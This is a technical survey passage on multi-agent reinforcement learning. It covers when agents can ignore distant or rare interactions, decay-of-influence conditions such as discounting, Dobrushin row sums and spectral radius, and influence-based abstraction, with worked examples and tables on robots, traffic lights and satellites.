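The share of joint states in interaction areas was a poor guide to how much coordination mattered. Map 4 had the smallest share in the table but the largest loss when robots ignored each other, while ISR had the largest share and almost no loss. The robots may never enter many of the states in an area, and may pass through a few of them on every route.

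A robot may need to plan for an interaction before it reaches the area where it happens. In another test, one robot could take either of two equally long passages, while its partner had a clear reason to use the upper one. An older planner, which ignored interactions until the robots reached them, chose a passage at random and needed 8.485 steps on average. With LAPSI, the first robot always took the lower passage, and the average was 8.

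### Links that move with the agents

Drones and cars can interact wherever they meet, so a fixed set of locations, such as doorways, can't capture their interactions. *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP* (DeWeese and Qu, 2024) gives each agent a location and lets it move at most one unit of distance per step. Transitions are independent, but two agents can affect each other's rewards whenever they are within a distance R. Agents within a larger distance V can communicate, and so can agents joined by a chain of such pairs. As agents move, both the reward links and the communication groups change.

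Since V is larger than R, agents have some warning before they interact. If two agents are more than V apart, and each moves at most one unit per step, then after c steps they are still more than V − 2c apart. They therefore can't affect each other's rewards for at least

c = (V − R)/2 steps, rounded down

With V = 9 and R = 1, an agent can safely ignore agents outside its group for four steps. After that, discounting reduces the weight of anything it failed to foresee.

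DeWeese and Qu analyzed three policies that use only information from within a group. In the Amalgam Policy, each group acts as if no other agents existed. The Cutoff Policy comes from a modified problem in which agents that lose contact never interact again. A third policy plans c steps ahead, takes the first step and then plans again. For this short-horizon policy,

loss in value ≤ 2γᶜ⁺¹/(1 − γ) × r

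where r is the largest total reward or penalty possible in one step. The bounds for the other two policies shrink at the same rate but have larger constants. Every two extra units of sight multiply each bound by γ. No policy of this kind can do much better in general, because there is a problem in which even the best one loses at least ½γᶜ⁺²/(1 − γ) × r.

The guarantee can require agents to see far. With γ = 0.9, bringing the short-horizon bound below 1% of the largest possible value takes c = 50, so agents must see 100 units beyond the distance at which they interact. A much shorter range was enough in the toy simulations. In one, two agents started 24 and 25 units from a target worth 100 and received a penalty of 500 if they came within 20 units of each other. The optimal value was 8.85. The Amalgam Policy got 6.74 with V = 25, 8.26 with V = 35 and 8.85 with V = 45.

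The Cutoff Policy scored −5.38 in this problem with V = 25, but it did better when staying together was rewarded. In a second simulation, two agents earned 20 per step while together and could split up to collect separate prizes of 120. The best plan was to split up and meet again, which scored 496.84. Under the Cutoff Policy, the agents stayed together and scored 400. Under the Amalgam Policy, they split up, lost sight of each other and never met again, scoring 234.40.

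Groups can also stay small enough to make large problems manageable. In a simulation with eight agents, no group had more than three members, so DeWeese and Qu only had to compute policies for three agents.

In the original model, a collision reduces reward but can't stop anyone from moving. A follow-up, *Thinking Beyond Visibility* (2025), extends the main results to agents that can block each other when they are close, and to rewards that depend on a whole group, such as a bonus once every member of a formation is in position.

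### Learning where the links are

In the planning methods described so far, the designer supplies the interaction pattern. Melo and Veloso also let robots discover it by giving each one an extra action, Coordinate. A robot that chooses it receives a penalty of 0.1 and tries to locate another robot, for example with a camera or by radio. If this works, the robot uses both positions to pick its next move. Otherwise it uses only its own position.

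The robot uses Q-learning with two tables. One covers its own states and includes Coordinate among the actions. The other covers joint states, but the robot fills it in only where it has chosen to coordinate, so most of it stays empty. Coordinating carries a penalty, so the robot learns to do it only where knowing the other's position raises its reward by more than the penalty.

The table below compares the rewards of robots that used this method, robots that trained alone, and robots that trained together but knew only their own positions. The last column shows the reward from planning with full information and is only a reference point.

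| Environment | Trained alone | Trained together, own position only | With Coordinate | Planned with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 12.1 |
| Map 2 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| Map 4 | −3.2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 16.4 |
| CIT | 9.8 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 11.1 |

Robots with the Coordinate action had no crashes in nine of the ten environments and very few in the tenth. In four environments, including Map 1 and Map 4, avoiding crashes meant that some robots did not reach their goals. The robots that knew only their own positions also avoided crashes in Map 4, but because they never reached their goals. Melo and Veloso expected their method to do worse where coordination requires knowing the others' actions or the positions of several robots at once.

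Later work learned coordination graphs that change with the situation. *Context-Aware Sparse Deep Coordination Graphs* (Wang et al., 2022) drops links where the estimated value of a pair of actions varies little.

Le and Ta learned links for a different purpose, to decide whose rewards each agent should learn from. Rewarding each agent only for its own results makes credit easier to assign, as with the traffic lights, but can make agents selfish.

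Their dependence graph has a link from agent j to agent i when j can affect i's next state, and the links can change with i's local state. The graph gives a meeting time, the number of steps before an action by j can first reach i. When j learns from an action, it counts i's rewards only from that time on. In a row of junctions, a traffic light would leave out the first three rewards of a light three links downstream because it can't have influenced them. This removes noise without changing the direction of learning on average. The bound on the experience needed falls by a factor equal to the number of agents if no agent can affect any other, but hardly changes if every agent directly affects every other.

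To find the graph, Le and Ta train two models to predict agent j's action. The first uses only j's state as input, and the second also uses agent i's state before and after the action. If the second model's predictions are clearly less uncertain, j's action has had a detectable effect on i's state, and the method adds a link. This may miss links that depend on where j is but hardly at all on what it does.

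They tested the method in Level-Based Foraging, a grid game in which agents gather food and some items need several agents. The scores summarize six scenarios, with two standard learning algorithms:

| Algorithm | Own reward | Shared reward | Learned dependence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

In the three ordinary scenarios, agents that learned from their own rewards consistently did better than those that learned from a shared reward. In the other three, every item needed at least two agents, but only the agent with the highest level received the reward. Learning from their own rewards failed in two of these three winner-take-all scenarios, whichever algorithm the agents used, because lower-level agents had no incentive to help.

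The learned graph brought no overall improvement in SMAClite, a set of simulated battles. An agent with an individual reward can gain there by taking the final shot at an enemy that others have weakened. In a battle of 25 units against 30, MAPPO did worse with individual rewards than with shared rewards or the learned graph. In a scenario where agents defend a corridor, shared rewards did worst.

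### Rare but costly links

The main objection to all these measures of sparsity is that they count interactions without weighting them by their effect on reward. In the doorway example, the robots depend on each other in one joint state out of 441, and robots that ignored this lost half the achievable reward. An interaction that happens once in 10,000 steps and reduces reward by 20,000 lowers the average reward per step as much as one that happens at every step and reduces it by 2. When Melo and Veloso raised the crash penalty, robots that couldn't avoid crashes did worse and their results became less predictable.

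A better test of whether agents can ignore a link is how much value they lose by acting as if it weren't there. By this standard, the first premise is about the consequences of ignoring links, and the fact that an agent has few neighbours is weak evidence for it.

Some methods handle rare but harmful events well because they never discard them. CoRe keeps every shared reward in its graphs, however unlikely, and finds the optimal plan, but only for small numbers of agents. In a Dec-SIMDP, the designer marks areas where the agents depend on each other, even if they rarely meet there. This works only if the designer knows where the danger is and the agents can see each other in time.

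Le and Ta discuss an agent that suddenly enters another's field of view, which no graph based on the second agent's current observations can predict. They regard the effect as negligible if it happens rarely. That is reasonable for a small disturbance but doesn't answer the objection about collisions. Their theoretical error guarantee is stricter, since it requires the approximate graph to be accurate in every state. But their practical method learns from an average over the states that agents visit, so a rare collision has little weight.

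In DeWeese and Qu's model, the bound depends directly on the size of a collision penalty, through r. If the penalty is five times as large as any other reward, agents must see about 30 units farther to have the same guarantee when γ = 0.9.

When agents can see only a short distance, heavy penalties can also trap them in a loop that DeWeese and Qu call penalty jittering. In a row of three cells, for example, the left cell might give a reward of 100 per step and the right cell 10, with a penalty of 500 for two agents in the same cell. One agent already occupies the left cell, and each can see only one cell away. The agent on the right can't see the other, so it heads for the left cell. In the middle cell it sees that the left cell is taken and turns back. Once back on the right, it has no memory of the other agent and heads left again.

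DeWeese and Qu reply that this doesn't contradict their bounds, which describe what happens as agents see farther. They suggest giving agents a memory but leave that for later work.

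## When an agent's effect fades with distance

The second premise in the case for separate learners is that effects fade as they pass from agent to agent. Discounting guarantees some fading in every network, but usually too little to justify a small neighbourhood. Noisy links and cautious policies can make effects fade much faster, though this is harder to establish.

### What discounting guarantees

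In their work on discounted rewards, Qu and colleagues define an exponential decay property. Take one agent and compare two starting points for the whole system. All states and actions within κ hops of the agent are the same in both, and everything farther away may differ. With the policies fixed, let Q be the total discounted reward that this agent can expect. The property holds if there are a constant c and a number ρ below one such that, for every agent, policy and κ,

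difference in Q ≤ c × ρ^(κ+1)

With ρ = 0.5, each extra hop halves what the rest of the system can change.

For discounted rewards, the interaction graph alone is enough to prove that effects fade with distance. If each agent chooses its actions based only on its own state, effects travel at most one link per step, so nothing outside an agent's κ-hop neighbourhood can affect it before step κ + 1.

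The expected rewards at steps 0 to κ are therefore the same from both starting points. From step κ + 1 on, the worst case is that the agent earns the largest possible reward r̄ every time from one starting point and nothing from the other. The difference is therefore at most

r̄ × (γ^(κ+1) + γ^(κ+2) + …) = r̄γ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ)

This is the exponential decay property with ρ = γ and c = r̄/(1 − γ), and it holds however strong the links are.

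Without further assumptions, no smaller bound is possible. Suppose the first agent in a row never changes its state, every other agent copies the state of the one before it, and an agent earns r̄ whenever its state is 1. If the first agent starts in state 1 instead of 0, an agent κ + 1 links away is unaffected until step κ + 1 and earns r̄ at every step from then on, which is exactly the worst case.

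The same reasoning applies to tasks with a fixed end and no discounting. If a task has 20 rewards, agents more than five hops away can affect at most the last 14 of them, and agents 20 or more hops away can affect none.

### How far is far enough

The largest possible value is r̄/(1 − γ), so the bound is γ^(κ+1) times that value. The table shows this factor for direct neighbours only, and the number of hops needed to reduce it to 1%.

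| γ | Bound at κ = 1 | Hops for a bound of 1% | Agents within that distance on a large square grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 6 | 85 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 12 | 313 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 43 | 3,785 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 458 | 420,445 |

Opposite corners of a 20 × 20 street grid are only 38 links apart. At γ = 0.99, the 1% guarantee requires a neighbourhood radius many times larger than that, so the neighbourhood would include the whole network. Even a 7-hop neighbourhood holds 113 junctions, and with 20 state-action pairs per junction, its table would have about 10¹⁴⁷ entries. The table is manageable at κ = 1, but the guarantee then bounds the effect of distant agents only at 98% of the largest possible value.

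Real effects may be much smaller than this worst case. Qu and colleagues prove a faster rate of decay for systems whose starting point matters less over time. If the distribution of each agent's state and action approaches its long-run form by a factor of μ per step, under any policy, then ρ = γμ. With γ = 0.99 and μ = 0.9, ρ is 0.891 per hop. Effects fade over time, and distance matters only because they take time to travel.

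### Learning from a truncated value

Truncation means estimating an agent's value from its κ-hop neighbourhood alone. A truncated value function averages the true values for all possible situations outside the neighbourhood, with any weights that add up to one. Since the true values differ from each other by at most cρ^(κ+1), every such average is within that amount of each of them. Nobody has to choose the weights, because they follow from how often each outside situation occurs while the agent learns.

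Qu and colleagues used this idea to build a learning method called Scalable Actor Critic. An actor-critic method alternates between estimating the value of the current policies (the critic) and improving those policies (the actor).

1. All agents keep their policies fixed for a number of steps. Each one updates a table of values for its neighbourhood, much as in Q-learning, but with the action that the agents actually take next in place of the best one. It treats the neighbourhood as if it were the whole system.
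2. Each agent then adjusts its policy slightly in the direction that its estimates favour. It counts the estimated values of every agent within κ hops, as well as its own, because its action affects them too.
3. The agents repeat both steps with the new policies.

The second step leaves out agents farther than κ hops away because their truncated values don't depend on this agent's action. During training, agents need to exchange information within κ hops. After training, each agent acts on its own state alone.

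The guarantee is weaker for learned values than for ideal truncated values. In the long run, the critic's error is at most 2/(1 − γ)² times the truncation bound, or 20,000 times when γ = 0.99. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1% would then require 1,443 hops instead of 458. The policies approach a point where small changes bring almost no improvement, but this may not be the best joint policy. Training time also grows with the number of state-action combinations in the neighbourhood.

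Qu and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, both with γ = 0.7. The first had eight agents in a row, each with states 0 and 1 and actions 0 and 1. Only the first agent could earn a reward, and only if its neighbour had been in state 1 one step earlier. An agent in the middle that chose action 1 always reached state 1 if the next agent along was in state 1, and did so with probability 0.8 otherwise. The best policy was for every agent to always choose action 1. The gap between the learned policy's reward and the best policy's reward shrank roughly exponentially up to κ = 4, with only small gains beyond κ = 1, and then levelled off. Qu and colleagues attribute the levelling off to harder training and noise.

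This was an easy case for truncation. Once all agents choose action 1, a neighbour's state changes the probability of success by only 0.2, so effects fade with distance much faster than discounting alone would ensure.

The second simulation had 36 wireless users on a 6 × 6 grid, each able to send data packets to access points at the corners of its block. If two users chose the same access point at once, neither packet got through, and packets expired after two steps. Agents with κ = 1 did better than independent learners, and agents with κ = 2 did slightly better still. The method also beat a benchmark based on ALOHA, a protocol in which users send at random times, even though the benchmark was given each access point's success rate and the learning agents weren't. Results were similar when the users were placed at random on the grid.

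At κ = 1 the guarantee allowed an error of 49% of the largest value, so the good results must come from links weaker than the worst case. But with γ = 0.7, a reward ten steps ahead counts for less than 3% of its value, so the simulations do not show whether such small neighbourhoods are enough for agents that look far ahead.

Tables also can't handle continuous states, such as temperatures. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the table with a weighted sum of features. The method starts from transition probabilities that are sums of d products. In each product, one factor depends on the current states and actions, and the other depends on the next state. The method multiplies the features of m agents to get dᵐ features for their neighbourhood, and uses these to approximate the value. With d =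 5 and five agents, there are 3,125 features regardless of the number of states, but the number of features still grows exponentially with the size of the neighbourhood. These features had advantages over generic neural networks in simulations of heating control and of coupled oscillators, which engineers also use to model generators on a power grid.

### When nothing is discounted

Under the average reward, a delayed effect counts as much as an immediate one, so the argument from discounting fails. Suppose again that each agent in a row copies the one before it, but the first now picks its state by tossing a coin at every step. If we switch the state of an agent d places before the last, the last agent's reward changes by r̄ d steps later. Discounting would reduce the effect on value to γᵈr̄, but under the average reward it is r̄ at every distance.

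In their work on average reward, Qu and colleagues argue from computational complexity that decay can't hold in general. In their example, each agent repeatedly picks a colour and earns a reward if its colour differs from all its neighbours' colours. The highest average reward is 1 only if the network has a colouring in which no neighbours match, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard with three or more colours.

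This shows that the best joint policy can be hard to find, but not that distant agents matter. The agents in the example choose colours without looking at the current state, so within three steps the starting state no longer has any effect. Each agent's value therefore depends only on that agent and its direct neighbours, and the decay property holds. The row of copying agents is a better example of how the decay property can fail.

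To rule out such cases, Qu and colleagues require every row of a matrix C to sum to at most some ρ below one. The entry in row i and column j is the coupling from agent j to agent i, and each diagonal entry is the combined effect of an agent's state and action on its own next state. This requirement is called a Dobrushin condition, after the mathematician Roland Dobrushin.

To see why this is enough, run the system from two starting points with the same random draws. Suppose that at some step each agent differs between the two runs with probability at most p. An agent can differ at the next step only because of agents that differ now, so it does so with probability at most p times its row sum, or ρp. After t steps the probability is at most ρᵗ. Nothing reaches the agent before step κ + 1, so

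difference in Q ≤ r̄ × (ρ^(κ+1) + ρ^(κ+2) + …) = r̄ρ^(κ+1)/(1 − ρ)

The bound doesn't depend on the number of agents. For example, a junction with four neighbours passes the test if each neighbour's coupling is 0.2 and the junction's effect on itself is 0.1, for a sum of 0.9.

In practice, the diagonal entry is the main obstacle. In the row of eight agents, a middle agent's own action can fully determine its next state, so its diagonal entry is 1 and its row sum is 1.2. Any agent with this much control over its own state fails the test, even if no neighbour affects it.

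A traffic queue fails for another reason. If at most five cars can arrive or leave per step, an empty road will have at most five cars at the next step, while a road with 20 cars will have at least 15. The two next-step distributions share no outcome, so the coupling is 1.

Qu and colleagues also tested for decay directly in 100 randomly generated systems, each with ten agents arranged in a line, and found it was common. But randomly drawn probabilities are seldom close to 0 or 1, so these systems are noisy, and the noise weakens every link. There is much less noise on a road where nearly every car that leaves one junction reaches the next.

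The row-sum condition also improves the discounted bound, because the two kinds of fading multiply. The rate becomes γρ and the constant becomes r̄/(1 − γρ). With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.9, the bound falls to 1% of the largest possible value at 19 hops instead of 458. On a street grid, a 19-hop neighborhood still contains 761 agents.

### Policies that weaken links

The row-sum test considers the worst possible change of action, even if the agents would never make it. Chakraborty and colleagues instead take the current policy π into account. They measure three kinds of sensitivity, each as a matrix of total variation distances:

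- Eˢ: how far a change in one agent's state can move another agent's next state while all actions stay the same.
- Eᵃ: how far a change in one agent's action can move another agent's next state while all states stay the same.
- Π(π): how far a change in one agent's state can move the probabilities of another agent's actions.

They combine these into

H = Eˢ + EᵃΠ(π)

The first term covers direct effects, and the product covers effects that pass through someone's action. Their condition for decay is that the spectral radius of H, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below one. The spectral radius determines how fast the powers of H eventually shrink.

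The product can link agents that aren't neighbours in the original graph. If a traffic light reacts to a camera two streets away and changes the queue at the next junction, then the street with the camera affects that queue within one step. A designer who counts hops on the street map would miss this link.

Their first example has two agents with two states and two actions each. Agent 1's next state is independent of everything, and agent 2's next state copies agent 1's action. An action can therefore change agent 2's next state completely, and a worst-case test gives a coupling of 1. But suppose agent 1 chooses action 1 with probability 0.55 in one state and 0.45 in the other. Switching agent 1's state then moves agent 2's next state by only 0.1. In general, if agent 1's policy moves by α when its state changes, then

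H = (0, 0; α, 0)

where the semicolon separates the rows.

The example shows how a policy can weaken a link, but not how it can affect the spectral condition. Influence runs only from agent 1 to agent 2, so both eigenvalues of H are zero for every α, even α = 1. The policy can affect whether the condition holds only if influence returns to the agent where it started. Suppose each agent's next state copies the other's action, and both policies move by α. Then H = (0, α; α, 0), and the spectral radius is α. With α = 0.1 a disturbance soon dies out, but with α = 1 it passes back and forth forever.

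If the agents copy each other's states directly, their actions have no effect on the next states, and the spectral radius is 1 under every policy.

A common way to make policies less reactive is a softmax rule. The agent gives each action a score and chooses it with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is the temperature. At a low temperature, the agent nearly always chooses the highest-scoring action, and at a high temperature, it chooses almost at random. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that an entry of Π(π) is at most L/(2τ), where L is the largest change that the other agent's state can cause in any score.

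This reduces reward. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and the right action differs between the states. The right action earns 1 and the other earns 0. If the scores equal the rewards, then L = 1.

| Temperature τ | Change in action probabilities when the state switches | Upper bound | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
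| 5 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

An agent that ignored its state and chose at random would earn 0.5. The policy with τ = 5 reduces the link to 0.1 by giving up nine tenths of what the agent could gain from using its state. The more an agent's reward depends on reacting to others, the more reward it loses when the system is made local in this way.

The τ needed to guarantee the condition can grow with the number of agents. In another example, one agent acts as a hub: it reacts to the states of all the others, and they copy its action. The condition is guaranteed only if τ is above (n − 1)L/2. With 100 agents and L = 1, τ must exceed 49.5, and at that level no single agent's state can change the hub's action probabilities by more than about 1%.

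Chakraborty and colleagues suggest starting at a temperature at which the condition holds with some margin. Designers can then either accept the lost reward or lower the temperature in stages, widening the neighbourhood each time.

### When the spectral test is misleading

To compare the spectral condition with the row-sum condition, Chakraborty and colleagues use the matrix

H = (0.6, 0; 0.6, 0.6)

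Agent 1 affects itself and agent 2, while agent 2 affects only itself. The second row of the interaction matrix adds up to 1.2, so the row-sum test fails, but both eigenvalues are 0.6. The paper concludes that κ = 10 brings the truncation error below 0.01.

Their own formula gives a larger error. The powers of this matrix are

Hᵗ = 0.6ᵗ × (1, 0; t, 1)

The factor t appears because an effect can cross from agent 1 to agent 2 at any of the t steps. If a change in either agent's state can change the immediate reward by at most 1, truncation leaves out at most the sum of (1 + t) × 0.6ᵗ over all t above κ.

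| κ | Tail without the factor t | Tail with the factor t |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.117 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.0007 | 0.013 |
| 16 | 0.0004 | 0.008 |

At κ = 10 the bound is therefore about 0.12, and it falls below 0.01 only at κ = 16. In this example κ is the number of future steps the calculation includes, not a distance, since the two agents are only one hop apart.

The factor t does little harm with two agents, but it becomes serious in a long row. Suppose each agent affects itself and the next one with weight 0.6. The spectral radius is still 0.6. If only one agent's reward varies, however, the bound on how much an agent d links up the row can affect its value is

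2.5 × 1.5ᵈ

This grows by 50% with every link because an effect can remain at any agent along the way before passing to the next, so the number of possible routes grows faster than the weight of each route shrinks.

The problem goes beyond a loose bound. In the row of agents where each copies the one before it and the first tosses a coin, H has a single 1 in each of its rows except the first, and zeros elsewhere. Its spectral radius is 0, the best possible result, yet every agent affects the value at the end of the row at full strength. The powers of H become zero only when the exponent reaches the number of agents.

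The theorem allows for this through the constant C in its bound on the size of Hᵗ, which is Cλᵗ with λ below one. In the copying row, C grows exponentially with the number of agents. A designer who wants to keep the neighbourhood from growing with the network therefore needs a limit on C as well as a small spectral radius. The stricter row-sum condition has the advantage of limiting C automatically.

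The theorem also does not yet provide a working method. Each agent can compute its own part of the error bound by exchanging messages with agents up to κ hops away, but the truncated values in the proof may require information about the whole system. Chakraborty and colleagues leave a fully local learning method to later work.

### One distant agent or all of them

Even if each agent's effect fades with distance, many small effects can add up to make truncation inaccurate. Suppose an agent at distance d can change another's value by 0.6ᵈ. In a tree where every agent has three links, 3 agents lie at distance 1, 6 at distance 2, 12 at distance 3, and so on. The table adds up the possible effects of all agents at each distance.

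| Distance | Effect of one agent | Total in a row | Total on a square grid | Total in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.24 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 0.00007 | 0.003 | 57 |

In the row and on the grid, the total soon becomes negligible. In the tree, the number of agents doubles with each link while each agent's effect falls by only 40%, so the total grows by a factor of 1.2 per link. For the total to fade in this tree, each agent's effect would have to fall by more than half with each link.

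The exponential decay property of Qu and colleagues already covers the total influence from outside the neighbourhood, because it compares starting points in which everything outside may change at once. The row-sum condition also adds up the influences and compares their sum with 1. With a coupling of 0.6 on each of its three links, every agent in the tree would have a row sum of at least 1.8 and fail the condition.

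Chakraborty and colleagues start instead from the effect of one agent at a time. They multiply by the number of agents to bound the loss from truncation for the whole system. With λ = 0.6 and a fixed C, κ must rise by about nine to keep the same guarantee when the number of agents grows from 100 to 10,000.

A condition can also count distance directly. Alfano and Rebeschini (2021), in *Dimension-Free Rates for Natural Policy Gradient in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, multiply each coupling by a weight that grows exponentially with distance before they add up the row:

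sum over all agents j of e^(β × distance to j) × coupling from j ≤ ρ, with ρ < 1/γ

If this holds for every agent, the effect of everything beyond κ hops shrinks by a factor of e^(−β) with each additional hop. Distant agents can still influence an agent directly, as long as that influence falls off fast enough to outweigh both their distance and their number.

For example, suppose an agent's coupling to itself is 0.2 and its couplings to its direct neighbours add up to 0.6. With γ = 0.9, the condition becomes 0.2 + 0.6e^β < 1.11, so e^β can be almost 1.52. The effect then shrinks to about 66% with each hop, whereas multiplying γ by the ordinary row sum gives 72%. The constant in front grows as e^β approaches this limit, so a designer may prefer slower decay with a smaller constant.

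Alfano and Rebeschini let policies depend on distant agents too, but require this dependence to fade exponentially with distance. Designers can ensure this when they choose the form of the policies, whereas the environment mostly determines the couplings between agents. The error from using only local information then doesn't depend on the number of agents.

None of these methods saves much in a dense network, where one or two hops reach almost everyone. Mean-field methods instead let each agent respond only to the average state of its neighbours. With 20 neighbours that each have two possible states, there are 1,048,576 combinations but only 21 possible averages. As Alfano and Rebeschini point out, averaging treats agents as indistinguishable. That may suit similar phones that share a radio channel, but it is a poor fit for a traffic junction with four neighbours, where it matters which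 road is full.

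## Replacing the rest of the system with a model of its influence

Truncation ignores whatever lies outside an agent's neighbourhood. An agent can instead keep its model small and add a forecast of how the rest of the system will affect it. In *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019) call this influence-based abstraction. They compare the agent to a waiter, who needs to know how long a dish will take but not how the cook prepares it.

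The method is relevant to the third premise, that a local model predicts an agent's own part of the system with small error. In principle the error can be zero, but the exact forecast usually takes too long to compute. Designers therefore train an approximate one and have to consider how much its mistakes reduce the reward.

### Local variables and influence sources

The designer first chooses the agent's local variables. They must include everything that directly affects the agent's observations or reward, but they needn't be close together in space. For a traffic light, they could be the queues on its approach roads.

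Some local variables change only because of other local variables and the agent's own actions. Others are also directly affected by outside variables or other agents' actions, which are called influence sources. For the traffic light, the influence sources are the cars about to enter from each incoming road. The rest of the city affects the queue only through these cars, so once we know that a car is about to enter, it doesn't matter whether it came from the stadium or the airport.

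The local model combines the local dynamics with a forecast of the sources:

P(next local state) = sum over u of P(next local state | local state, action, u) × I(u | history)

Here u stands for one combination of source values, and I is the influence distribution, which gives the probability of each combination after a given local history. Suppose a queue will be long with probability 0.7 if cars arrive from upstream and 0.3 if they don't. If arrivals have probability 0.25 given the history, the queue will be long with probability 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4. If arrivals have probability 0.75, the queue will be long with probability 0.6.

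The history matters because past local events carry information about what is happening outside. For example, cars that left the junction by one road may drive round the block and return by another. The agent needs to remember only enough past variables and actions that the rest of its history would not improve the forecast. This selection is called a d-separating set, and standard algorithms can find a smallest one from a diagram of which variables affect which.

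### The rover and the satellite

In one standard example, a rover drives toward a goal on Mars while a satellite passes overhead. The satellite can plan a route and send it to the rover, which makes the rover's moves more likely to succeed. Planning drains the satellite's battery, and other rovers may need its help too.

The rover's local variables are its position and whether it has a plan. The only influence source is the satellite's decision to send a plan. The rover can leave the battery and the other rovers out of its model as long as it can estimate the chance that a plan is coming. A plan stays available once it arrives, so the rover only has to remember whether and when one arrived.

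To see how this memory helps, suppose the satellite is either charged or flat, with equal probability. A charged satellite sends a plan with probability 0.5 at each step until it has sent one, and a flat one never does. Each step without a plan makes it more likely that the satellite is flat:

| Steps without a plan | Probability that the satellite is charged | Probability of a plan at the next step |
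|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

A forecast without memory would give the same probability every time, so the rover might keep waiting for a plan that is unlikely to arrive.

Oliehoek and colleagues calculate how much smaller the rover's planning problem becomes. In the full problem, the rover has to consider the satellite's battery and everything the satellite has seen and done, because the satellite's decisions may depend on all of it. With L positions, B battery levels and a satellite that can read its own battery, the full problem has 2LB × (2B)ᵗ states at step t, while the local model has L × (t + 2). For 100 positions and five battery levels, the full problem has 10 trillion states at step 10 and the local model has 1,200.

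Computing the influence distribution still requires tracking B × (2B)ᵗ combinations of battery level and satellite history, or 50 billion in the example. The abstraction avoids multiplying this number by the rover's 100 positions, but the number still grows exponentially. The exponential growth disappears if the satellite follows a controller with K internal states rather than a rule that depends on its whole past. With K = 4, the calculation tracks only 20 combinations at each step.

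### When the abstraction loses nothing

The main theorem of Oliehoek and colleagues is that, in problems with a fixed number of steps, an agent that plans with the exact influence distribution does as well as one that plans with a model of the whole system. The agent's rewards and observations depend only on local variables, and after every local history the formula gives these variables the same probabilities as the full system does. Any policy the agent could follow therefore earns the same expected reward in both models, so the best policy in one is also the best in the other.

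The theorem assumes that the other agents' policies are fixed. A fixed policy may be any rule that determines an agent's next action from what it has seen and done, including a learning rule such as Q-learning. But the influence distribution is specific to those policies, so a designer who changes them needs a new distribution.

The theorem also guarantees only a best response to the other agents, so the two lights on the avenue could still both end up favouring the side streets.

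The exact distribution is rarely available. If the record at a junction shows whether a car left by each of two roads, it has four possible values per step, and so about a trillion possible histories after 20 steps. Each history needs its own set of probabilities, which may be hard to compute. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, therefore train a neural network on simulated histories so that it can estimate these probabilities for histories outside its training data. They run the full system for a limited number of episodes to collect the data, then use the local model for the much longer search for a good policy.

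### Few sources rather than weak ones

The resources the method needs depend on how many combinations of source values the forecast has to cover and how much history it uses, and hardly at all on how strongly the sources act. A junction with four incoming roads, each of which may or may not deliver a car at the next step, has 16 combinations, whether the arriving cars slow traffic slightly or fill the junction completely. A hundred sources with two values each have about 10³⁰ combinations, even if their influence is weak.

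Influence-based abstraction therefore suits sparse systems well but some nearly decomposable systems poorly. Each agent in the ring of twelve has two strong sources of influence, while each of the two weakly tied groups has six weak ones, which a designer would do better to ignore or average.

A designer can sometimes replace many sources with one. If an agent's reward depends only on how many of 100 other users are sending data, the count can serve as a single source with 101 values. Forecasting each source separately also saves work, but it is exact only if the sources are independent given the history. Suppose two roads into a junction start at the same traffic light, which lets cars into only one road at a time. Separate forecasts for the two roads would sometimes predict cars from both at once.

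Even with few influence sources, the local model can be large if the agent has to remember a long history. Oliehoek and colleagues show this with two robots that search a house for a lost object. The second robot has only one influence source, the location of the first, which determines whether the first robot finds the object. To predict that location, the second robot needs the full history of its own location, the object's location, and whether anyone has found the object. In a house with ten rooms, the local model at step 4 has 320 billion states, about four times as many as the full problem. If the object stays still, the robot starts in a known room, and its moves always succeed, the local model shrinks to 15,360 states, compared with about three million for the full problem under similar simplifications.

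Researchers have often called all such problems "weakly coupled". Witwicki and Durfee (2011), in *Towards a Unifying Characterization for Quantifying Weak Coupling in Dec-POMDPs*, objected that the term covers a mixed collection of structural properties, and set out to put them on a common scale. (A Dec-POMDP is a standard model of cooperating agents that each see only part of the system.)

The method in their earlier paper, *Influence-Based Policy Abstraction for Weakly-Coupled Dec-POMDPs*, relies on most of an agent's choices not affecting anyone else. They argued that agents then need to coordinate only their influences on each other, not their full policies. Suppose a satellite with five battery levels decides at each of three steps whether to send a plan to a rover. It has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, policies that depend on the step and the battery level. If its battery runs down predictably, each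 policy leads to one of four outcomes for the rover: a plan at step 1, 2 or 3, or no plan. A planner can search through these four influences instead of 32,768 policies, however strongly the plan affects the rover.

### What a wrong forecast can cost

Congeduti and colleagues bound the reward an agent loses by planning with an approximate forecast:

loss in value ≤ 2h²|R| × ε

Here h is the number of steps, and |R| is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step. The error ε is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and forecast probabilities, for the history where that sum is largest. This is twthe total variation distance for that history. Because the local model averages over the forecast, its error about the next local state is at most ε. The factor h² appears because a mistake can happen at any of h steps and affect up to h rewards.

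The bound soon becomes useless as the number of steps grows. With 100 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and an error of 0.01, the bound is 200, which guarantees nothing because the largest possible return is 100. Reducing the bound to 1% of the largest return would require an error of 0.00005.

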